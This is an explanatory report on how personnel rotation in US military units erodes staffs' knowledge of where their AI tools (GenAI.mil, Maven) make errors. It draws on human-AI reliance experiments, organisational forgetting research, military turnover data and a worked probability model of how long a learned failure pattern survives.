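# Personnel rotation and what military units know about their AI tools' errors

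## What does a unit know about its AI tools' errors, and where is that knowledge kept?

Military staffs now do part of their daily work with AI tools, and people who use a tool for months find out where it goes wrong. For example, an intelligence analyst might notice that a language model (a program that writes text in response to plain-language requests) leaves out the date when it summarises an old report, and start checking the dates. But rotation, the regular movement of people into and out of a unit through reassignment, deployment and discharge, takes her away within a few years, and the unit loses what she knew unless somebody who stays has learned it too.

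No study seems to measure this loss for AI tools. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how people learn a machine's errors, research on how organisations forget, accidents with older military automation, and the practice of armed forces up to late 2026. None of it exactly matches the case of a staff officer using a chatbot.

### The tools and the people who use them

The main example is GenAI.mil, a portal that the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) opened in December 2025 to give service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added Grok and a military version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that staff may use this version of ChatGPT for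 controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department also plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks.

Reported user counts for GenAI.mil conflict. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher number. Both can be right if Mazol's total was already old, and it may have been, since Fortune (2026) had published the same 1.7 million at the start of the month. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon's technology chief had claimed 1.5 million people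 were "using AI every day", which is hard to believe given Mazol's half million. Daily users matter most for learning a tool's errors, because someone who opens the portal twice a year has little chance of seeing a pattern.

Most of the work is paperwork. OpenAI's intended uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, include summarising policy documents, drafting contracting papers, writing internal reports and helping with research and planning. Staff have also built more than 100,000 agents, small programs that each use a model for one task.

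The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, is used much closer to operations. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, and uses computer vision to pick out objects in the imagery. Pentagon officials credit it with helping the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. A mistake in a list of targets can kill people, which makes it far more serious than an embarrassing mistake in an award citation. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), authorised Marines at any echelon of the commands on the Marine Corps' list have been able to get an account since 1 October, so the tool now reaches ordinary staffs.

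### Failure patterns and the error boundary

A failure pattern is a kind of input or task on which an AI tool errs more often than usual, and which a user could learn to recognise. Much of what people say about these tools' errors is too general to count. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some officials have doubted GenAI.mil's results because language models make things up. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help a user decide what to check. A user who knew that the model dropped dates from old reports, for example, would know which summaries to check.

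Reliance knowledge is the wider term for what a person or unit knows about when to accept, check or ignore a tool's output. It includes the tool's failure patterns and the jobs on which checking is a waste of time. The defence official quoted by Oliverio gave a very coarse example, recommending Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with text.

A user has calibrated reliance when they rely on a tool where it is right and check or override it where it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes leaders who accept an automated answer without a second look, and others who fail to act because the system gave no recommendation. He adds that nobody yet knows to what extent this happens in Army units under the stress of combat. Under-reliance means rejecting right outputs or needlessly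 redoing them. It gets less attention, though MeriTalk reported that the Marine Corps' AI lead said in July 2026 that some Marines "just jump in" while others are very hesitant. Such hesitation is only a rough sign of under-reliance, because a Marine who never opens the tool also avoids its wrong answers.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give these ideas a formal shape. In their setting an AI receives an input x and recommends an action, and a person then accepts the recommendation or does the task herself. They write her picture of the AI as a function

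m: x → {T, F}

where T marks the inputs on which she trusts it and F the rest. The error boundary is the line between the cases a tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and it can take the same form. Let b(x) be T, for "trust", wherever the tool's output is right, and F, for "do not trust", wherever it is wrong. Perfectly calibrated reliance is then m(x) = b(x) for every input. Over-reliance is m(x) = T where b(x) = F, and under-reliance is the reverse. A person's reliance knowledge is good to the extent that her m resembles b.

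An accuracy figure is the share of inputs for which b(x) = T. It doesn't identify which inputs those are. If a tool gets 95 of 100 reports right, its five errors could fall among the hundred in about 75 million ways, and its accuracy would be 95% in each case.

Bansal and colleagues built a game whose payoffs show what the missing part is worth. The player decides whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earns 4 cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16. Working out the answer without the AI always succeeds but earns nothing, which stands for the time it takes. A player who always accepts can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, and a player who never accepts also gets zero. So the 80% figure alone is worth nothing to her. If she learns that the AI errs on exactly the blue squares, she can work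 those out herself and accept the rest, for 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. (The game's designers could make the boundary as simple as that. Whether people learn messier ones from experience is a question for experiments.)

Real tools seldom fail on every input of a given kind. A language model may drop the date from one in four old reports, for example. The user then has to decide how much risk to tolerate, and the game's payoffs can be generalised to find the limit. Let p be the chance of an error on a given kind of input, g what the user gains by accepting a right output instead of checking it, and c what she loses by accepting a wrong one. Accepting is better than checking when (1 − p)g is greater than pc, or equivalently when p is less than g/(g + c). In the game that limit is 4/20, or 20%. The limit is high for a briefing slide, where a mistake does little harm, and close to zero for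 a target list. Two staffs with the same tool can therefore be right to trust it on different inputs, and one office's rule of thumb may be bad advice for another.

The boundary can also move without any change in personnel. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor using a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly, so what she learned now leads her to trust the system where it is wrong. The vendors of the models on GenAI.mil also release new versions, so a unit's knowledge of when to rely on them can go out of date in the same way.

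### An invented intelligence section

This example and its numbers are invented. A brigade of a few thousand soldiers has a ten-person intelligence section in its headquarters. On an ordinary day, the section receives about 200 reports from patrols, drones, neighbouring units and a partner army. A language model summarises each report, and about ten of the summaries are wrong in a way that matters, so its accuracy is 95%.

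Over eighteen months, the staff have learned twelve of the model's failure patterns, all of them ordinary mistakes. For example, the model merges two units with similar names. It drops the date of an older report, so that a sighting from last month reads like one from this morning. It reports something as fact when the source said "possibly", and it counts one convoy twice when two patrols have reported it.

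On an ordinary day, 30 of the 200 reports fit one of the twelve patterns, and those 30 account for eight of the ten bad summaries. The staff read the originals of those reports and catch the eight errors. A staff that knew only the 95% figure and read 30 originals at random would catch one or two, and would have to read about 160 to catch eight.

### Heads, transactive memory and written things

Most reliance knowledge starts in somebody's head, because keeping it there takes no extra work. A holder is a person in the unit who knows a given failure pattern. In the invented section, four of the twelve patterns are on a checklist and the other eight are only in people's heads. Of those eight, three are known by several people and five have a single holder each. One sergeant, who has always dealt with the partner army's reports, is the only holder of three patterns. When she moves to her next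 posting, the section immediately goes from twelve patterns to nine. When someone who knows only shared patterns leaves, the section loses none at first. How fast the total falls depends on the rate of rotation and how many holders each pattern has.

Her replacement may already know about some of the errors, because GenAI.mil is the same portal at every American base. Someone who used it in their last job may have learned, for example, that a particular model loses dates. Rotation can therefore replace some of the knowledge it removes. But newcomers won't have learned elsewhere about errors that depend on local material, such as the two enemy units with similar names or the odd format of the partner army's reports, or about faults in an agent that somebody built for one office.

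A group also has transactive memory, which is its shared knowledge of which member knows what. Argote and Ren (2012) describe how it develops in *Transactive Memory Systems*. As people work together, they see who is good at what. They take questions on a subject to the person who seems to know it and bring her new information about it, so she learns more and the others trust her more. The section's captain doesn't know how the model mangles the partner army's reports, but for most purposes it is enough that he knows the sergeant does.

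Rotation damages transactive memory both when people leave and when they arrive. Once the sergeant has gone, the captain's knowledge of whom to ask is no longer useful. An analyst who arrived last month may know the answer from an earlier posting, but nobody thinks to ask her. Argote and Ren cite research on surgeons whose results for the same operation differed greatly between hospitals, and they suggest that what surgeons and their colleagues had learned about each other did not carry over to a new team. They also cite evidence that moves between firms have the greatest effect when groups move rather than individuals. By that reasoning, a staff should keep much of its transactive memory if it deploys together but lose it if its members leave one at a time.

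The evidence comes from companies, hospitals, laboratory groups and computer models, and none of it involves soldiers or AI tools. AI tools may also slow the growth of transactive memory. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists talked less before making decisions than crews with paper ones, and communication, especially early on, helps build transactive memory. It is a guess that AI tools have the same effect on a headquarters staff.

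Finally, a unit can keep this knowledge outside people, in procedures, checklists, logs, and the tools themselves. Argote and Ren note that organisations suffer less from turnover when they rely on routines, because the steps of a routine do not depend on who carries them out. Some military projects already move knowledge into tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an Army chatbot that draws on approved guidance about waivers and procedures, so that recruiters need to ask senior colleagues less often. It also describes a Pentagon task force that embeds with units and builds agents for them, one of which cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A builder who knew that the model loses dates could make such an agent copy the date from every report, and the fix would remain after the builder left. However, the task force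 relies on trained "champions" to spread its tools, and champions also rotate.

A written record includes failure patterns only if someone enters them. Air Force Materiel Command plans to enter every AI use case in a registry and create a way to capture lessons learned, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The registry will show where the command uses AI tools, but people would have to record the errors they encounter as lessons learned.

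Written records stay behind when people rotate out, but a newcomer may not know that the file exists, and the reason for a step often leaves with whoever wrote it. In the invented section, one line on the checklist requires staff to open the original of any report that mentions either of two enemy units with similar names. After both units move away, a new lieutenant sees no point in the line and deletes it. A month later, two other units with similar names arrive. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The vendor fixes the model so that it no longer drops dates, but the section keeps checking every date by hand because nobody still there knows why the checks began.

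## Do experienced users really learn when a tool errs?

The intelligence section in the invented example learned twelve failure patterns in eighteen months. If real staffs learn far fewer, or learn wrong ones, they lose less to rotation than the example implies. In experiments, people learn some of a tool's failure patterns by using it, mostly simple, consistent ones in settings where they find out at once whether the tool was right. They miss other patterns, including some that would seem easy to spot, and they form false beliefs about the tool.

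The participants in these experiments were crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), volunteers and gamers rather than soldiers. The experiments show what people learn in a short session, but a posting lasts years. Many of the experiments also used much simpler systems than today's language models. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, describes a fragmented field that researchers have not revisited in light of modern AI.

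### Simple and consistent errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used their assembly-line game to find out which error boundaries people can learn. They hired 25 crowd workers for each version of the game and gave them feedback after every object.

One player's record shows how she learned that the AI erred only on small circles. She accepted its advice on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to override it on small red circles. She was then surprised to lose money on small blue circles. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that the colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before about round 45. So she needed dozens of objects, with feedback after each, to learn a two-word rule, and for much of that time her version of it was too narrow. The invented section's checklist line about two similarly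 named enemy units is too narrow in the same way.

Players earned less when the tool erred on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it erred on one. They also generally did worse when the objects had more features, and an intelligence report has far more features than a coloured shape.

To test consistency, the researchers varied the chance q that the AI errs on an object that fits the pattern and the chance r that it errs on any other object. With r at zero and q at 100%, 85% or 70%, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100% as the game went on. With q at 85% and r at 15%, it stayed near 50%. The rule was still worth knowing in that version, because accepting advice on an ordinary object earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, while accepting it on an object that fitted the pattern lost 13 cents. But a player who followed the rule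 still lost 16 cents on about one ordinary object in seven, and each loss looked like evidence against the rule.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the players learned. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and some of those people may have tried and failed to learn. There is also little to compare the results with, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

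Language models are not as consistent as the AI in the easy versions of the game. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing, context length or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict. In the invented section, the model errs on 8 of the 30 reports that fit a pattern (27%) and on 2 of the other 170 (about 1%). Errors outside the patterns are too rare to confuse anyone much, but 27% is far below the lowest q in the game. Nearly three out of four checks on reports that fit a pattern find nothing wrong, so an analyst could easily decide that the pattern isn't real.

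### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 people who already knew their task. They were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each player judged 40 clips alone, then 40 with advice from a simulated AI assistant and the correct answer after each clip, then 40 more with advice but no answers.

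The assistant was right on 75% of clips for everyone, but the type of error it made varied by group. For one group, its ten errors in each set of 40 clips were split evenly between stalled vessels labeled as flowing and flowing vessels labeled as stalled. For another, nine of the ten were stalled vessels labeled as flowing, and for a third, nine were flowing vessels labeled as stalled. A nine-to-one skew is about as simple as a failure pattern can be, and the players had seen the right answer to every clip in one of the two sets.

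Few of them noticed. Asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% said no or were unsure. Of the 33 players whose assistant erred more in one direction and who answered a question about which direction that was, nine chose the right one, 21 thought the errors were equal and three chose the wrong one. At least most of the players recognized that they didn't know, so a newcomer who asked them about the assistant would have got an honest answer.

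Yet the nine best players, who averaged 88% without help, rejected about four in five of the assistant's wrong answers, while the weakest group rejected just over a third. Players also resisted wrong advice better when the assistant mistook flowing vessels for stalled ones, and they recognised flowing vessels best when working alone. They seem to have caught errors because they knew blood vessels, without learning much about the assistant.

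The same thing can happen in a headquarters. An analyst who has followed an enemy brigade for a year will notice when a summary puts it in the wrong valley, whether or not she knows that the model confuses place names. When she leaves, her unit loses ordinary subject knowledge, some of which a good replacement may bring. So a commander who sees experienced staff catch more of the model's errors can't conclude that they know its failure patterns.

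Subject knowledge also helps people learn a tool's error patterns. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 crowd workers were given machine translations of 16 spoken French passages. A separate program had to answer a question from each English text. Participants could accept each translated sentence or spend points on a professional translation, and they lost points if they left in an error that made the program answer wrongly. People with intermediate or fluent French got better with practice, but the 13 with only basic French did not. They tended to under-rely on the machine, buying more translations than they needed. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if it holds for military translation, staff who can't read a partner army's language may use a translation tool for years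 without learning where it fails.

### False beliefs about a tool

People also start with assumptions about AI, which feedback only partly corrects. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 crowd workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers chose language models that were as accurate as the people on each topic.

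Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, they adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and then slowly. Even after sixteen sets, those judging the more accurate agents still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

To study beliefs about separate skills, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that models a score as depending on the answerer's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They used participants' predicted scores to estimate how able each participant thought the AI was at each topic. Participants learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing scores that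 contradicted this. When the less accurate models disappointed them in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had been too low.

A staff officer with the same habit would assume that a model that writes a good policy summary can probably add up fuel stocks too, and she would stop trusting the summaries of a model that got the fuel wrong. The experiment can't show whether she would still do this after a year, because participants saw only a score for each set, the models are old, and each topic came up four times.

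Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people respond more clearly to how often a tool errs than to where. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on the one, three or five that were either simplest or most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward for a correct diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The bids measure willingness to use the tool, so participants may still have noticed which diagrams it failed on. The researchers suggest that people learn a tool's limits more easily when these match what they already expect, but they proposed this after seeing the result, and it still needs testing.

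The experiment closest to military work came from an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II played a small battle in which they could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had planted failures in the helper so that it performed badly in about a third of the attack waves. For example, if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the helper's marines stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy.

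Players who understood such a failure could switch the helper off, but they could also prevent the failure, and did so by moving their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left. They reached this understanding after the researchers had explained the helper's actions to them in detail. The study found no evidence that play alone significantly improved understanding or performance. The planted failures followed fixed rules, as in the easy versions of the assembly-line game, but these rules combined details that players had no obvious reason to connect, and the players were also busy fighting a battle.

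Before the explanations had an effect, players had made up their own. Some said the helper was "scared of the big enemies" or got overwhelmed. Others called it terrible after a few failures and were reluctant to use it again. A few understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. These beliefs were hard to change. Similar ones could easily spread in a headquarters, because a claim like "it gets confused by long reports" sounds like experience whether or not anyone has checked it.

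### What makes a pattern learnable

These experiments suggest that people are most likely to learn a tool's failure pattern if they soon find out when the tool was wrong, and if the pattern is frequent, consistent and recognisable by a visible cue. Staff work often lacks several of these conditions.

How soon users learn of a tool's errors, if they do at all, depends on the task. An analyst can check a summary against the original report in a few minutes. If the tool labels a blurred shape in a drone image as a missile launcher, she may not learn whether it was right for weeks, or ever, because nobody visits the site or a strike destroys the evidence. Experienced staff will therefore tend to know more about a model's errors in summarising than about its errors in identifying objects or predicting what an enemy will do, although the latter are often more dangerous.

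A lack of feedback can also make people trust a tool more. Inkpen and colleagues asked their players to rate the assistant out of five after each set of clips. The average rating was 2.45 when players saw the correct answers and 3.32 after the set without them, though the assistant's accuracy stayed at 75%. People in an office that rarely checks its tool may come to think well of it for the same reason.

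Some users get more feedback because they question the tool's output. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations by the user's skill and by whether something had gone wrong. In their main analysis, 24% of the least skilled users' conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, partly because they tried harder tasks, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users'. The comparison doesn't follow individuals over time, so it doesn't prove that people learn with practice. It is also partly circular, because pushing back against the model both counts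 as skill and makes a failure visible.

Even in a busy office, each person may see a given kind of error too rarely to learn it. In the invented section, the twelve patterns together cause eight errors a day, so an average pattern causes one every day and a half. If ten people share the reports evenly, each receives an error of a given kind about once in fifteen working days, or 25 times in eighteen months. Someone who opens the original of one report in five discovers five of the 25. Five discoveries spread over a year and a half are easy to attribute to bad luck.

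The sergeant who reads all the partner army's reports is much better placed to learn when the tool errs. Every error in those reports comes to her, so she sees ten times as many as she would if the section shared the reports out. Specialising probably allowed her to learn her three patterns, and it is also why nobody else knows them.

Cues matter because a user has to recognise a risky case before she knows whether the output is wrong. Han and colleagues found that people responded most to translations that were visibly incomplete or unnatural. They had the most trouble with errors related to topic, although the system did worse on sports than on science. Language models usually write smoothly even when they are wrong, so the cue that helped people most in that study is often missing. The user then has to look for a cue in the input, such as the age of a report.

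### What an experienced staff probably knows

By these standards, the section in the example could well know that its model drops dates from old reports. The cue is easy to see, old reports arrive often, and anyone who opens the original can spot the mistake. The section could also know that the model errs on units with similar names, though its understanding of that error may be too narrow.

Other patterns are harder to learn. When the model turns "possibly" into a fact, the summary contains no sign of it, so only people who regularly read the originals are likely to learn the pattern. Double counting a convoy is even harder to spot, because each patrol report is correct and somebody has to compare the two. Staff may discover the double counting once, after an embarrassing briefing, without learning what triggers it. A section that checks only when something looks odd probably understands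 fewer than twelve patterns well.

The beliefs that most need checking are those that stop people from gathering more evidence. If an office decides the model is useless for supply figures and stops using it for them, the office won't find out whether the belief was wrong or whether an update has since made it wrong. Likewise, an office that thinks it can safely skip the originals of short reports won't see the model's errors on those reports. In Stall Catchers, six players said they ignored the assistant, and four of them became less accurate than they had been without it.

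Someone who leaves a unit therefore takes away a mixture of right, half-right and wrong rules about when the tool errs. Losing the wrong ones does the unit no harm, and a newcomer who was never told to avoid using the model for supply figures may try it and find that it works. But the people who remain usually can't tell which of the leaver's rules were right, because they rarely have a record of how often each rule caught an error.

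## How fast does knowledge leave a unit when people rotate?

An American military unit loses roughly a third of its people every year. It can lose a much smaller or much larger share of what it knows about its AI tools' errors when they go, depending on how many people know about each failure pattern and whether those people leave together.

### How long people stay

Each US service sets a minimum time on station, which is the time between permanent change of station (PCS) moves to new long-term postings. In *Military Compensation* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared these minimums with how long people actually stayed. GAO reported that the minimum within the continental United States was 36 months in the Navy and Marine Corps and 48 months in the Army and Air Force. Overseas, it ranged from 12 to 36 months. A posting to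 Germany normally lasted at least 36 months for someone who brought family and 24 for someone who went alone, while a posting to Afghanistan lasted at least 12.

People can leave before the minimum if they qualify for an exception, such as a promotion or a training need, or get a waiver. The services kept too few records of these for GAO to work out why people had left early, but they had figures for the median stay. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly medians, in months, for postings in the continental United States.

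| Service and years | Official minimum | Median stay, enlisted | Median stay, officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, 2009–2014 | 48 | 34–38 | 32–34 |
| Navy, 2001–2014 | 36 | 36–38 | 25–33 |
| Air Force, 2003–2014 | 48 (36 before 2009) | 44–51 | 35–43 |
| Marine Corps, 2008–2014 | 36 | 26–32 | 24–35 |

By 2014, the median officer in every service was leaving a post before the official minimum tour was up. The Air Force raised its minimum by a year in 2009, and over the next five years its officers' median stay fell from 43 months to 37. The official tour length is therefore a poor guide to how long a unit will keep somebody. Average stays were longer than median stays throughout, because a few people stay in one place for a very long time. Members of the Marine Corps Band, for instance, generally stay more than ten years.

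These figures are old, but people still move often. GAO's *Military Compensation* (2025) reports that more than 400,000 service members moved to a new duty station in 2024, and the news site Task & Purpose says military families move every 18 to 36 months. The Pentagon now wants fewer moves.

If everyone stays T months and arrivals come at regular intervals, a unit loses 12/T of its people each year. That is a third with 36-month tours, half with 24-month tours and everyone with 12-month tours. GAO (2001) reported that about a third of all service members made a permanent change of station (PCS) move each year. It also put the average time between moves at about two years, which would suggest that half moved each year, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

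*Personnel Turbulence*, a RAND study (Hix, Shukiar and colleagues, 1998), counted the Army's moves in more detail. It reported 409 moves in 1997 for every 1,000 officers and 646 for every 1,000 enlisted soldiers. These totals overstate turnover because they include people joining the Army, who left no unit. In an army of constant size, as many people join as leave, so about half of the joining and leaving moves were departures. Adding the moves between postings gives about 33 departures a year for every 100 officers and 43 for every 100 enlisted soldiers. Both numbers are slightly too high because someone who goes away on a long course moves twice. The enlisted rate corresponds to an average stay of about 28 months.

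Hix and colleagues point out that soldiers also change jobs within a base, such as when they are promoted, and that their data on moves leave this out. A section can therefore lose people sooner than the PCS figures suggest. The sergeant in the invented section, for example, could move to another office on the same base after eighteen months, though for a while her old colleagues could still go and ask her questions.

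Deployment adds to turnover because some members stay behind and others arrive to replace them. Lippiatt and Polich (2010), in *Reserve Component Unit Instability*, used monthly personnel records to follow 153 deployments of Army reserve units from 2003 to 2008. Of the soldiers who deployed, 40 to 50% had been in their unit for less than a year. Between 25 and 40% of the people assigned to a unit a year before mobilisation had left by the time it mobilised. About 30% of those in the unit on the day it deployed stayed behind. Turnover was highest among officers. Their later study of unit leaders, *Leadership Stability in Army Reserve Component Units* (2013), reported the same patterns in active units, which can recover faster because their members train full time.

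Together, the 2010 figures suggest that someone who was in a reserve unit a year before mobilisation had about an even chance of deploying with it. If 60 to 75% were still in the unit at mobilisation and 70% of those deployed, then 42 to 53% of the original members deployed. The true figure may be a little higher, because some of the people who stayed behind were new recruits who had not finished their training. A reserve staff that learned a tool's failure patterns a year before mobilisation could therefore expect about half of the people who learned them not to deploy.

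The Army coped with this turnover fairly well. It trained the newcomers in what they had missed, and no unit reached the theatre late. It knew what they had missed because weapon qualification and training on roadside bombs are scheduled, so a commander can see who was absent. But there is no attendance record for a pattern in an AI tool's errors that two analysts worked out in March, so nobody will notice that the people who arrived in June never heard of it.

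### How long a failure pattern survives

Suppose that everyone in the invented section serves for 36 months and that people arrive at regular intervals. A member picked at random then has anything from 0 to 36 months left, and every value is equally likely. The chance that she has gone after t months is t/36. A pattern that nobody has written down disappears when its last holder leaves. If it has h holders who come and go independently, and none of them teaches it to anyone else, the chance that the section has lost it after t months is

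(t/36)^h

| Holders | Chance of loss after 12 months | Chance of loss after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 (33%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Two | 1/9 (11%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| Three | 1/27 (4%) | 8/27 (30%) |

Having more people who know a pattern helps a great deal in the first year and less in the second. After 36 months everyone in the office today has gone, including all who knew the pattern. With h people who know it, a pattern survives on average for 36h/(h + 1) months, which is 18 months with one person, 24 with two and 27 with three, so the third adds only three months. To keep a pattern longer, the people who know it have to teach it to new arrivals.

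At the faster 1997 turnover rate for enlisted soldiers, the first-year risks would be about 43%, 18% and 8%. A pattern known only to three enlisted soldiers would be twice as likely to disappear as in the table.

Of the section's twelve patterns, four are on the checklist, five are each known to only one person, and three are each known to several people. If "several" means three, the section can expect to lose 5 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/27, or about 1.8 patterns, in the first year. After two years it will have lost 4.2 on average, and after three years it will have only the four on the checklist, if nobody has deleted them.

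With all twelve patterns, the staff catch eight of the ten bad summaries the model produces on an ordinary day and miss two. If each pattern accounts for the same number of errors, they miss about 3.2 a day after one year, 4.8 after two and 7.3 after three. The model's accuracy is still 95%, so the captain couldn't tell from its performance figures that the section is missing more errors.

These are averages, and the loss in a given year can be far from 1.8 patterns, especially when one person holds several. Because the sergeant alone holds three patterns, there is a one-in-three chance that the section loses all three within the year. If five different people each held one of the five single-holder patterns, the expected loss would be the same, but the chance of losing three or more of the five would be only 21%. The section with the sergeant also has a better chance of losing none of the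 five in a year, at 30% if two other people hold the remaining two patterns, compared with 13% if five people hold one each. A section that relies on specialists can therefore go a year or two without a loss and then lose a quarter of what it knows at once.

Staff also learn new patterns as they go. The invented section learned its twelve in eighteen months, or eight a year, and at that pace it would easily replace the 1.8 it loses in the first year. But it probably learned the common, obvious patterns first. Those that only a specialist sees often will take longer to learn again. Suppose that each person who takes over the partner army's reports needs L months to learn a pattern from scratch and then leaves after T months in the job. Whoever holds the job will know the pattern for this share of the time:

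1 − L/T

If learning a tool's errors takes nine months, the section has that knowledge 75% of the time with 36-month tours and 25% of the time with 12-month tours. Someone working alone on a 12-month tour would never learn a pattern that takes more than a year to notice.

Dividing the reports among analysts makes this worse. An analyst who would discover only five errors of a given kind in 18 months would discover about three on a 12-month tour before leaving. Such tours aren't rare. Hix and colleagues write that the Army's short overseas tours, mostly in Korea at the time, needed a replacement for every post every year.

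### When the holders leave together

The calculation based on the number of holders is most likely to go wrong in assuming that people leave independently. Three analysts who arrived in the same summer may well have learned together that the model confuses two enemy units. If they all serve 36 months, they will also leave in the same summer. The chance that the section loses this knowledge within a year is then 1/3, the same as with a single holder. Assuming independent departures would give 1/27, which understates the risk by a factor of nine.

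Events that remove a whole section at once have a similar effect. Let c be the chance that the section breaks up within the year, for example because the brigade reorganises or because most of the staff go to fill another unit. The chance of losing a pattern with h holders is then

c + (1 − c)(1/3)^h

With c at 10%, the risk is about 13% with three holders and still 10% with ten. Beyond the first two or three holders, teaching the pattern to another colleague in the same office lowers the risk very little. Teaching it to someone elsewhere, or writing it in a file, lowers the risk more because the same event is less likely to remove that copy.

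A personnel office can also make departures more regular than chance would. If exactly three people leave a section of nine in a year, the chance that both people who know a pattern are among them is 3/9 × 2/8, or 1/12, slightly lower than the 1/9 in the table. The main benefit of staggering departures is that it prevents whole groups from leaving in the same summer.

When an entire headquarters is replaced at the end of a deployment, everything the outgoing section knew but never wrote down leaves within a few days, no matter how many people knew it. The incoming section starts with the checklist and whatever it picked up in the handover, and the share passed on can shrink further each time one unit relieves another. The outgoing section still remembers the patterns it learned, but many of them concern a partner army whose reports it will no longer receive.

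### What companies forget

The holder arithmetic depends on its assumptions, so it would help to know how fast real organisations lose what they have learned. Economists call this organisational forgetting and usually study it through what it costs a company to make each unit of a product. If experience lasts, that cost should fall as total output grows, but if experience loses its value over time, the cost can rise again, especially after a slow period.

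The best-known case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War, when shipyards built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that the yards' experience lost value over time. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building, since switching to a different ship raises a yard's costs even if nobody has forgotten anything. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

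Economists have had a similar dispute about aircraft production. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that a model in which past experience loses value fitted one manufacturer's costs much better than a model in which experience lasts and costs simply fall as more aircraft are built. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disagreed. Two of the three had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how they accounted for parts shortages, strikes and the demands of airlines that needed spares from unfinished planes. With those included, forgetting explained much less. They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes on the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, and quickly returned to normal.

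These objections are good reasons to distrust any single rate of knowledge depreciation taken from a factory. But a strike is a poor model of rotation, because strikers return to the same jobs, and in this case the managers had stayed at work throughout. A staff section whose members have moved to four different bases is much worse off. A factory's drawings, machine tools and fixed procedures also preserve much of what its workers have learned, while most of what the invented section knows is only in people's heads.

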